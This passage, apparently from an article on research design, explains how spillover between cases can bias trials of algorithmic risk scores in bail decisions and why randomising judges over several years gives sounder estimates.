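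An alternating trial can also overstate the effect, because a judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings may start to ignore them when every file has a score. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case's score affected decisions in other cases and found no significant evidence that it did. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that came with a score, so it could not detect either problem. The paper's simulations show how an estimate could go wrong, but they don't show how real judges respond.

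The paper's solution is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see scores in all their cases and others see none. This needs many judges, because with only a few, a difference between lenient and strict judges could look like an effect of the software. Trials of oversight measures should also randomise judges, because a judge who has to write down her own estimate in half of her cases may start making one mentally in the rest, which would hide the benefit. These trials should last years rather than weeks, since the early change in Kentucky later faded.
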